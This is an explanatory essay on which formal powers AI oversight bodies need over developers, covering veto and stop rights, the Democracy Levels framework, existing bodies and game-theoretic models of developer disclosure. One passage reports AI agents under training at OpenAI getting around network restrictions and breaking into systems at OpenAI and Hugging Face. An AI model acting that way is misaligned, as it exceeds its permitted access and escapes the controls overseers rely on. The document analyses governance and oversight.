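# The formal powers an AI oversight body needs to constrain developers

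## Oversight bodies and the formal powers they can hold

An AI oversight body is a standing group outside a developer's management that monitors or constrains the developer. Developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train and release advanced AI models. Some oversight bodies belong to governments, one belongs to the United Nations, and some were created by the companies they monitor. Their powers can range from a right to comment on a company's plans to a right to halt them.

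Voters could elect an oversight body's members, as they elect a city council. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot to match the population, have experts brief them, and ask them to reach conclusions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sketches an assembly in which 100 UK citizens spend 60 hours considering how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion. A multi-stakeholder body divides its seats among affected groups, such as companies, workers, civil society and governments. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), argues for regulating AI this way, with a seat for every stakeholder.

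Being included in a decision does not by itself give someone power over it. A footnote in the chapter describes a late, nearly empty hearing at a Texas city council, where a speaker asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in. When the mayor replied that she was already doing so, the speaker asked, "With any power?"

A formal power is an enforceable right set down in a law, charter or contract. A company may also listen to people who have no such right, such as a respected scientist, but only as long as it finds this convenient. It also matters who can rewrite the document, because a company that can do so alone can remove any power it comes to regret granting. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has some protection against this. Its charter requires any amendment to be approved by Meta, a majority of the board and a majority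 of the individual trustees who hold the board's funds (Oversight Board, 2023).

### One release, seen from outside

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it. Before the release, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and decide what standard it has to meet. At release, managers decide whether to launch, to which customers and on what terms. Afterwards, people use the model in ways nobody tested, faults emerge, and the company patches, restricts or withdraws it.

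Before a launch, an outside body could read the test results, run its own tests or ask for a stricter standard. At the launch, it could consent, refuse or attach conditions. Later, it could investigate an accident and order changes. How much it achieves depends on its rights and when they apply. If it receives the safety test results a week after launch instead of a week before, it has the same documents but can do far less with them.

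An information right lets an oversight body see documents, examine systems or interview people, and it may or may not carry a penalty for refusal. For the release, the body could request the full test reports, access to the model before the company adds its safeguards, or an interview with the engineers who ran the tests. A penalty makes a large practical difference. Under the Oversight Board's charter, the Board may ask Meta for information "reasonably required" for its deliberations, and Meta undertakes to supply it within legal and privacy limits, but the charter sets no penalty for refusing.

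An agenda right lets a body decide which questions come up and when, rather than just answer the questions it receives. For example, the body can insist on discussing a model's ability to break into computer systems before the launch date, even if the company would rather discuss something else. The Oversight Board has part of this right. It chooses its own cases from user appeals and Meta's referrals, and it can add policy advice to a case. But it can issue a policy advisory opinion independent of any case only if Meta requests one.

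A proposal right goes further by letting its holder propose the exact wording of a decision, which others must answer, amend or vote on. For example, an oversight body could propose "no launch until an outside laboratory has repeated the biological-weapons tests" rather than comment that it has "concerns about biology". The developer may still reject the proposal, but it has to reject that specific condition, and anyone can later check whether the developer met it.

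### Vetoes, stops and the default outcome

A veto is a right to block a proposal, which leaves in place the default outcome, or whatever happens if the parties do not agree. Much of the power that people tend to credit to the veto comes from this default.

An oversight body's power over a release depends partly on what happens if it does not reach a decision. If the company's charter forbids a launch without the body's consent, the model is not released when the members refuse, cannot agree, or never meet. If the launch instead goes ahead after thirty days unless two-thirds of the members object, a divided body cannot stop it, even though the members, their views and the model are the same.

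A veto also can't stop a developer from continuing to sell a model already in use, because that requires no new proposal. If the developer proposes tighter safeguards and the body vetoes them as too weak, the old, even weaker ones stay in place. The body would need a power to stop, meaning a right to halt the training, release or use of a model whether or not anyone has asked for approval. This would include training runs already under way and models that already have customers.

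Vetoes and powers to stop are hard powers, meaning rights whose use binds the developer. The power to make binding rules and control over the developer's money or board seats are also hard powers. A rule can govern many releases in advance, for instance by barring any model above a certain level of ability from launching without outside testing.

The power to appoint directors affects a release only indirectly. The appointing body chooses directors who oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive decides whether to launch. The body need never express a view on the release itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has this kind of power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can replace directors but have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If they disliked a release, they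 would have to find directors who disliked it too, probably some time before the launch.

Rights to obtain information, put items on the agenda and make proposals are not hard powers, because the developer can hand over the documents, hold the discussion, answer the proposal and still launch. Most of the disagreement about oversight bodies depends on whether these steps would change what the developer does, which is an empirical question.

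An oversight body can also be captured, meaning that it serves the developers it is meant to oversee. A captured body may keep all its formal powers, but its members stop using them or use them as the developer would like. Who appoints the members and who pays them therefore matter even when the charter grants strong powers.

### Three things people mean by budget control

Proposals for AI oversight often include control of "the budget", and it is not always obvious whose.

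Budget powers may cover the oversight body's own funds, in which case their purpose is to protect the body. Facebook, now Meta, made a trust responsible for overseeing its Oversight Board's funding and reviewing the board's annual budget (*An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019). Under the later charter, Meta funds the trust, the trustees approve the operating budget, and nobody may make a member's pay depend on how the board rules. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, writing as members of that board, argue that oversight bodies for AI companies should have irrevocable funding so that a company cannot punish an unwelcome decision by taking money back. In the case of the release, secure funds would let a body hire its own testers but would give it no control over the developer's spending.

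Control of the developer's funds or computing power is a hard power. Training a large model and serving it to customers both take many specialised chips, so a body that had to approve each allocation could refuse the chips for a launch or for the next training run. It also matters what happens if the body does nothing. The work stops if allocations lapse every quarter unless the body renews them, but continues if they run until the body objects.

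An oversight body may also control a regulator's funding. A legislature, or another body with a say in public spending, can decide how many inspectors and test engineers the regulator employs. This might matter a great deal over several years, since a regulator with no engineers will struggle to use whatever legal rights it has. But this power is indirect and can't stop an imminent launch, and the same body can weaken the regulator by cutting its funding.

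These are different powers with different holders, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. If a securely funded oversight body rules against its sponsor, for example, we still know little about what would happen if that body could cut the sponsor's supply of chips.

### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues offer the most developed scale for how much power a public process holds over an AI decision, which they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The scale starts from a "unilateral authority", an entity such as a company or a government that can decide something without meaningful checks. It measures how much of the decision that entity has handed to a democratic process, which they define as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. They modeled the scale on the levels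 engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine.

The public process can take on five roles, and each level from L1 upwards adds one. It can inform a decision, specify one in wording that the authority could put into effect directly, and bind the authority. Binding processes can also start automatically when a condition that everyone knows in advance is met. The fifth role is metagovernance, which means deciding how and when such processes happen. The original running example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI systems, while the table applies the same levels to the release of a model.

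| Level | What the public process does | The release of a model at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Managers decide alone |
| L1 | Informs | The developer convenes an assembly when it likes, picks the question and interprets the answer |
| L2 | Specifies | An assembly writes launch conditions, which apply unless the developer amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The conditions apply, so long as they are lawful, feasible and within the assembly's remit |
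| L4 | Initiates | Every model above a stated level of ability triggers a binding assembly |
| L5 | Governs the process | Public bodies also decide what triggers an assembly and how it runs |

The step from L1 to L2 matters more than it may seem, because it changes the default. The developer still has a veto at L2, but if it does nothing, the assembly's conditions take effect. L4 adds something like an agenda right, because the developer no longer chooses when to ask.

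A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer whose release decisions are at L2 while its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, is at L4. Grants of power can also be temporary, with an authority agreeing to be bound for two years or until a model passes a particular test.

A developer's advance commitments can greatly affect how much power a public process has, even if the participants and their discussion stay the same. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one clause in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues class this as arguably a move from L0 to L1. They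 write that it could have been L2 with a fixed procedure for editing the principles and accepting or rejecting them, and L3 with a binding promise to adopt them.

They place the Oversight Board at L4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind Meta, and at L1 for its policy opinions, which are not binding. They add that the Board was not designed to be democratically representative. The level therefore measures a body's power over a particular decision, not whether the body represents the public.

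The paper's main warning is that an authority that hands more power to a deficient process risks "binding to a poorly made decision". It assesses the quality of a process by whether the participants represent the population, know enough, have time to deliberate, produce something usable and can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow what happened. It also considers whether the authority is legally and technically able to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. A process that falls short on these counts may be good enough for advice but unfit to block a release. The paper predicts a backlash where a weak process receives more power than its quality justifies.

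The framework comes from a position paper and combines a classification with design tools. The paper does not test whether developers at L3 behave differently from developers at L1. The framework also fits some bodies better than others. It treats access to information as a mark of a good process rather than a power in its own right, and it has no obvious level for a trust that appoints a majority of a company's directors. In assessing which rights change a developer's conduct, the levels are most useful for identifying who decides by default. The rest of the assessment has to rely on the list of separate rights.

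### What present bodies hold

Six bodies come up repeatedly in this debate: the Oversight Board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors; the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models; and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses research.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Softer rights | Hard powers over a developer |
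|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta, partly with the co-chairs it had picked; now a committee of the board, with formal appointment by trustees | Requests information, chooses cases, makes recommendations that Meta must answer publicly | Binding rulings on content cases |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | At first Anthropic's board; now the trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Receives notice of certain major actions, advises the leadership | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
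| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's directors | Reviews safety evaluations | Can delay a release |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, as employer | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Fines and restrictions on a model, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government, as employer | Tests models by agreement with developers | None |
| UN scientific panel | The UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Publishes assessments | None |

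Companies, governments and sitting members choose who fills these seats. The public does not elect the Oversight Board's members or Anthropic's trustees, and neither group is chosen by lottery. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees in October 2026 as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and Stubbs, with a fifth seat vacant. They may be excellent trustees, but nobody outside the company and the trust had a vote on their appointment.

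The trust's row is the least certain, because accounts of its powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes only the power to elect and remove directors, and adds that the trust's shares carry no other vote on general stockholder matters. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original announcement, mentions a right to notice of certain major actions, which is weaker than a right to approve them. Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is not public. The table therefore lists no veto, though one may exist.

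### Three positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about which powers an oversight body should have. Advocates of hard powers argue that a body must be able to bind or stop a developer, because a company under commercial pressure will ignore any advice that would block a launch. Others would prioritize powers to demand information and public answers, because they think a developer that must open its records and explain itself in public will change much of its conduct without being ordered to. Opponents of hard powers for oversight bodies argue that such a body may be ill-informed, captured or unaccountable, so it should advise and investigate but leave binding decisions to institutions better suited to make them.

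## The case for powers to bind and to stop developers

Advocates of hard powers expect developers to follow an advisory body's advice on small matters but not on large ones. A developer can easily accept advice to spend a few more days on testing, but advice to give up a launch is much harder to accept.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this view. It argues that people lose control of AI by giving that control away, one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. Anthropic's published rules already tell its models never to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for the models, but it leaves open who has the power to shut a model down, who decides to use that power and who is accountable if nobody does.

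### What control requires

On one definition, control is a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, with something to lose by failing to act. Suppose outside testers discover, a week before a launch, that a model can break into a bank's computers. They need access to the model to detect this, and they need a way to challenge the launch with someone who has to reply. Stopping the launch requires authority over the release. Reversing it later requires a technical way to withdraw the model, which the developer gives up if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. If nobody can reverse a decision, control has to be exercised before the decision takes effect.

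Most current arrangements let outsiders challenge a developer but not stop it. Companies build AI systems and make the decisions about them, independent evaluators examine the systems and give warnings, and governments regulate within their own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no developer that has yet described who outside the company could stop any of its work. The European Commission is an exception because it can restrict a model, though only within the EU.

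Supporters of these powers care about timing as much as authority. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The incident is weak evidence for giving an outside body the power to stop developers, because OpenAI could have halted its own tests at any time in those two months, but its staff did not understand what they were seeing.

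Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can refuse, who outside it checks the decision and with what powers, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. A reply counts as an answer only if it contains four things:

- the name of a person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
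- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

The last item addresses a common weakness of formal powers. A right to stop can sit in a charter for years without anyone knowing whether it works. OpenAI's board used its clear authority to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but he was back within a week. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not treat the number of stops as a score, however, because frequent stops may reflect either careful supervision or sloppy earlier work.

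### Why a warning needs an order behind it

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that this plan leaves out three features of bank supervision. The bank does not control its supervisors' pay. Supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. They can also intervene, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

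The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team paid from a pooled fund, with the power to stop a short, published list of activities. It could halt a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, the closed environment where developers test them.

This is the best argument in the paper because it explains how a power to stop developers could change their conduct without being used. A supervisor who can eventually issue an order may get most of what she wants with a letter, which a company could ignore if it knew no order could follow. Counting how often a body uses its hard powers is therefore a poor way to measure their effect.

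An unused power may also mean that its holder is timid. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. When a supervisor takes little action, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company is behaving well or the supervisor is putting off a confrontation.

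Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their measures would work. They list fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the flight recorder, and describe them as illustrations rather than evidence that such arrangements transfer to AI. They also disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### Publication, contract and law

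They do not ask for any of these stops yet. Their plan has three stages, and they demand only the first now. In that stage, a developer publishes a record of its important decisions and the names of the people who hold each power. It also publishes how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and what must be finished before the next step begins. A developer can do all this alone. In the second stage, a contract gives an outsider the power to impose a stop, and in the third, a law makes the arrangement last.

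Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with publication because it is less risky for the developer that goes first. A developer that describes its own governance reveals little about its technology, but one that binds itself to stop while its rivals continue could lose years of work. The contract's stops on training and release would therefore take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, just as a treaty can require a set number of ratifications. Even then, a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work somewhere the contract did not apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract will bind only willing developers, and that the rest will need legally required licensing and reporting, backed by sanctions.

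They also sketch an independent body, which belongs to the second rung. Its five to seven members would judge the developers' answers against the four requirements and publish their verdicts with reasons. They would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No developer or fund being judged would have a seat. A levy would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. The body would dissolve if no developer or fund took part within two years.

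The independent body that Rosenbacke and colleagues outline has no power to stop anything. One precedent is Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who say publicly whether a bill is legally sound before parliament votes. The government can ignore their advice, but only openly. Elsewhere, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that only the independent body could extend a supervisor's emergency stop. That would be a hard power, so the body's final powers are unclear. They think that warnings and reports fall short of control, yet their outline relies rather heavily on publicity.

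### Borrowing from research review boards

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for binding authority because ethics reviews produce much knowledge about risks that nobody has to act on, and the paperwork can become a substitute for changing the decision. They want universities, funders and other institutions to set up committees with a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research when they find a credible risk of harms such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human control. Researchers would remain free to investigate and publish. The proposal does not cover the commercial release of a model, so it is useful here for its precedent and reasoning.

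The closest precedent is the institutional review board, a committee that approves research on human subjects. The United States built its present system after the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment even after penicillin became available. Sahoo and colleagues borrow several features of these boards:

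- They decide before a study begins, when it is easiest to change.
- Researchers cannot go ahead without approval.
- The board keeps its authority while the study runs.
- An institution without a working board can lose its federal research funding.

The default outcome gives the boards much of their strength, since a study that nobody approves does not start.

Sahoo and colleagues admit four limits of review boards. The boards consider risks to participants and have no authority over harm to anyone else. They cannot control how others use the findings. Their quality varies, and a board without enough money or expertise may miss harms. An institution's culture can also undermine its board despite formal protections against retaliation.

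The limits on scope are serious for AI, because most of the harm feared from a model would fall on outsiders after its release. Review boards show that research institutions can function when they need prior approval, but offer much less evidence that a committee could predict what a model will do in the world. The evidence that the boards reduced harm is also fairly weak, since it compares research before and after they existed, and much else in medicine changed in those decades.

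The paper includes a small mathematical model of why voluntary restraint fails. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be an institution's restraint, and *r̄* the average restraint of its competitors. The institution's payoff is

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where β is the advantage of taking work that more restrained competitors refuse, γ is the prestige of behaving ethically and κ is the cost of restraint. If every institution chooses its best response and all behave alike, restraint settles at γ / (2κ + β). With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), this comes to 0.15.

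A veto then raises restraint to whatever level its holder enforces, but the model defines a veto that way, so it cannot show that one would work. Setting β to zero removes the competitive advantage, yet restraint rises only to 0.25. Most of the shortfall is due to the direct burden that restraint places on the institution, which would remain even without rivals. The model also calculates how much harm an institution prevents by multiplying enforcement by the amount of ethics review, so a veto without any review prevents no harm.

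### Assemblies that set rules and governments that enforce them

A more ambitious design would put the public in charge. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto from One Project, a group that promotes participatory democracy, proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should be for, which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards companies must have. A permanent body of technical experts, answerable to the assemblies, would turn these decisions into enforceable standards.

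Enforcement would take several forms. States could withhold advanced chips, whose supply chain a few democracies control, or apply laws such as the EU's AI Act. The public could own enough shares in large AI companies to govern them. One Project also lists taxes, conditions on subsidies, lawsuits and local measures such as Amsterdam's 2022 moratorium on data centres.

Existing governments and institutions would exercise most of these powers, as One Project acknowledges. The assembly would draw a red line, and a government would then have to withhold the chips or impose the fine. Unless a treaty or statute obliged it to act, a government that disliked the red line could decline to enforce it, and the assembly would have something closer to a right to make proposals than a power to stop developers.

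Public shares are the main exception, because an institution independent of any administration would hold them and could vote them itself. One Project wants public ownership partly because of what happened to American broadcasting. Congress declared the radio spectrum public property and gave broadcasters binding duties, which industry lobbying weakened over the following decades. The example counts against relying on binding rules alone. But One Project thinks governments are most likely to acquire such shares in a crisis, when an AI company needs public money, so this power may come too late for the decisions people most want it for.

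### Narrower demands

Yoshino and Lemos ask for much less. They want independent bodies that make binding rulings on specific decisions by an AI company and issue recommendations, which the company could reject but would have to answer publicly. Members would have fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would judge the company against standards that it could not change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos think Anthropic's trust falls short of this model because its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it.

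This design has the advantage of a working example, the Oversight Board, which has issued more than 200 decisions with binding orders to leave content up or take it down. But restoring a post costs Meta very little, while delaying a major model could cost a developer a large part of its revenue, so a company's acceptance of binding rulings on posts does not show that it would accept them on its main product. Meta has also adopted many of the board's non-binding recommendations, so binding force cannot explain all of the board's influence.

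In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including the pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary commitments are not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The passages in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* are milder than a call for hard powers. In them, the signatories ask developers to contain such models securely and, by default, to cut them off from outside networks. They also ask for an international body to standardise good practice and track containment failures, which organisations would have to report to it. The reports would eventually become public.

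Compulsory reporting gives the new body a right to information, and a standard binds a developer only if a law or contract requires compliance. None of the three requests would let the body halt training or a release. The letter is good evidence that many experts distrust voluntary promises, but weaker evidence of which hard powers they would support. An earlier statement went further on enforcement. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

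The October letter, as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, also blames some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, ordinary security inspections might prevent more of them than a power over releases would.

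### Does competition make restraint unstable?

Most of these proposals rest on the argument that a developer slowing down alone loses ground to its competitors, so each developer moves faster than it thinks wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders of the largest developers made a similar argument in September 2026. According to Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*, more than 1,250 researchers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that nobody yet has the technical means or the institutions to control the speed of the whole industry.

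Suppose, for example, that developers A and B each choose whether to launch now or wait for more tests. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A launches | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by launching whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore launch and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

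Suppose an oversight body can stop A but not B. If it uses the power, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, B launches anyway, and the public may be no safer. Knowing this, the body's members might reasonably decide that the world is better off with their own careful company in the lead, and so never use the power. A rule that binds both developers gives each a payoff of 3. The competition argument therefore supports binding rules across the whole industry, with inspections to catch cheating. It gives much less support to a body that can stop only one company, which is the kind a company can create for itself.

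The right remedy also depends on the payoffs. If launching alone were worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would be very damaging, each developer would prefer to wait as long as the other did. They would then need reassurance about each other more than compulsion, and a trusted inspector who reported what both were doing might be enough. Chief executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did may be in this situation, or they may be in a prisoner's dilemma and trying to sound responsible, and it is impossible to tell which from their statements alone.

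Developers have sometimes held back on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model out of concern that hackers could use it, and Anthropic said it had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Competition therefore does not rule out restraint by one company. But OpenAI only delayed one model and Anthropic only stopped one kind of testing, at a time when security failures had embarrassed both companies. These decisions are little evidence of whether either company would give up its place at the frontier for a year.

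Competition can also reward care. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that hospitals and banks will prefer a developer that can show who checked its system, because they must later defend their own decisions. They add that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and investors ask for that evidence. Even a developer without rivals might skip expensive tests, as the calculation from Sahoo and colleagues implies, so the case for binding rules does not depend entirely on competition between developers.

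### Who should hold the powers

An industry-wide rule could come from a regulator, a treaty organisation or a supervisor under contract. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, would place federal examiners inside American developers. The competition argument is not a reason to prefer an elected body, a citizens' assembly or a multi-stakeholder body. One Project concedes that any binding standard would help, but also argues for a democratic one on grounds of legitimacy, resistance to capture and durability.

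Legitimacy is a good reason to think the public is entitled to decide, but it is not evidence that developers would behave differently. One Project cites polling in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules, but those respondents would not necessarily support a panel that could stop a release.

The argument about capture is more promising. Assembly members chosen by lot have no donors to please. But the technical body would be easier to influence, because it would be permanent, would write the detailed standards and would probably have to recruit from the small group of people who understand these systems, many of whom have worked for developers. A new government may find a democratic rule harder to repeal, but could still stop enforcing it.

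Members of a powerful body can also have very little power themselves. Sahoo and colleagues insist that the communities most exposed to military AI should hold binding authority, but their sample university committee gives community representatives only two of its eight votes, and a veto needs five.

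## The case for putting information and public answers first

An oversight body can hold a veto and still decide very little if it doesn't understand what it is voting on. Supporters of information rights think this is usually the case, and they would address it first. They want the body to see test results, question the people who ran the tests, and receive a public answer, with reasons, to each recommendation it makes. They think these rights give a body most of its influence, even when it can also block a release.

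They also expect to get such rights sooner, because a developer that opens its records can still launch on schedule. Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with publication for much the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access, but no power to intervene.

### Who decides when only the developer understands

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, make the argument precise with an economic model. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as its managers, can together carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that someone who couldn't tell them apart would rather choose none than pick at random. Each party can spend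 effort to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*.

An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. That project is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the better his interests match hers. Since α*B* is more than nothing, she approves a project she cannot assess. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

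EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose an oversight body may block any of 100 releases until the developer changes it, but understands only 20 of them, while the developer understands all 100. The body makes its own decision on those 20 and relies on the developer's judgment when it approves the other 80. If the two want the same thing half the time, the power to block changes about ten of the 20 releases the body understands.

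If *B* is 1 and α is 0.5, the body's payoff is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 if the developer decided everything alone. If the body understood 40 releases, its payoff would be 0.7, so doubling its understanding doubles the gain from its formal right, from 0.1 to 0.2. A body that understands nothing gets 0.5 with or without the right.

Advocates of hard powers can use the same arithmetic. If the developer always understands its own releases and nobody can overrule it, the body's payoff stays at 0.5 however much it learns. The model therefore supports giving information to a body that has some power, or that can pass what it learns to someone with power, but it doesn't support the idea that knowledge is enough by itself.

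Approving a release without examining it also makes sense only if such a release is, on average, better than none. A body that feared a catastrophe might refuse everything it could not understand. Aghion and Tirole describe a related case in a footnote, where a veto can be a way of getting information. If one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove which one it is, the principal can withhold approval until the agent rules that project out.

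A veto can also discourage developers from sharing information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent decides whether to share something he already knows that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If she can overrule him, he shares it only if he expects to do better when she is informed and chooses than when he keeps real control. For example, a developer does better to keep quiet if it understands 90% of its releases and the body's preferred version would be worth 30% as much to it as its own. An agent whom nobody can overrule does not face this risk, so a developer might tell an adviser what it would hide from a body with a veto. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result about sharing information would survive many changes to the model, and the effect can reverse when interests are close enough. A sensible reading is that a veto helps the body get proof it knows to ask for,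 but may hurt when the body does not know what exists.

In the model, a principal with more subordinates pays less attention to each, and a principal deciding on a product that will soon be obsolete investigates briefly or not at all. A body that covers several developers, each in a hurry to release before its rivals catch up, could easily fall below 20%. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. More staff and earlier access would probably help such a body more than a stronger veto.

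### Why self-reports lose their content

Information rights are much less useful if the developer only has to describe its model in its own words. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who can send any message without penalty to an uninformed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the range widens as their interests diverge.

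Lecture notes from Columbia University use the standard example, in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. Let θ be how safe a model is, and let *a* be how much freedom a regulator gives the developer to sell it. The regulator wants *a* to equal θ. The developer always wants a little more freedom than that, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The payoffs are

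regulator: −(a − θ)²

developer: −(a − θ − b)²

Suppose the developer can report either "unsafe" or "safe", with the dividing line at *x*. A regulator that hears "unsafe" knows only that θ is below *x*, so it allows the average, x/2. If it hears "safe", it allows (1 + x)/2. A developer whose model lies exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal has to lie halfway between the two responses:

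x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "unsafe" and "safe" reports falls at 0.3. The regulator allows 0.15 after an "unsafe" report and 0.65 after a "safe" one, so it treats a model with a safety of 0.35 the same as one with 0.95. With a bias of 0.2, the developer reports "unsafe" only for the worst tenth of models. At a bias of 1/4, the line reaches zero, so the developer reports every model as "safe" and the regulator allows 0.5 whatever the report. A finer scale does not help at these biases, since even three grades of report need a bias below 1/12.

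Nobody has measured *b* for an AI company, and the exact threshold depends on how the example is set up. But the lesson applies quite directly to safety reports. A developer's statements are useful on matters where it has little reason to misreport, such as which tests it ran first, and least useful where a launch depends on them.

The same reasoning applies when an oversight body gives advice, with the body now as the sender. It may know what outside testers found, or what the public would tolerate, and it wants more caution than the developer does. If managers expect it to object to every launch, they learn nothing about a particular launch from its objection. They would learn more from advisers who shared most of their aims, but choosing such advisers is also an effective way to capture the body. It is better for the body to bring evidence that managers can check.

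*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is then informative. The developer with the best test result publishes it, the next best has to publish so that nobody thinks its model is worse than it is, and so on until only the developer with the worst result has any reason to withhold it. This works if everyone knows that each developer has a result to publish. An oversight body can help by naming the tests in advance and repeating some of them itself.

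Another possibility is to make developers worse off if they lie. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews variants of the model in which a sender reveals everything if it is penalized for lying or cares enough about looking honest, though each result needs rather special assumptions. Penalties for false statements create the first motive, and public answers may create the second, because later events can contradict them. This is a good reason to prefer public answers to private briefings.

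Two-way conversation also helps in one of these variants, but it does so by making the outcome of a meeting partly random, which is a weak argument for interviewing engineers. The usual argument, that an interviewer can compare two engineers' accounts with each other and with the logs, is stronger.

### Patrols and alarms

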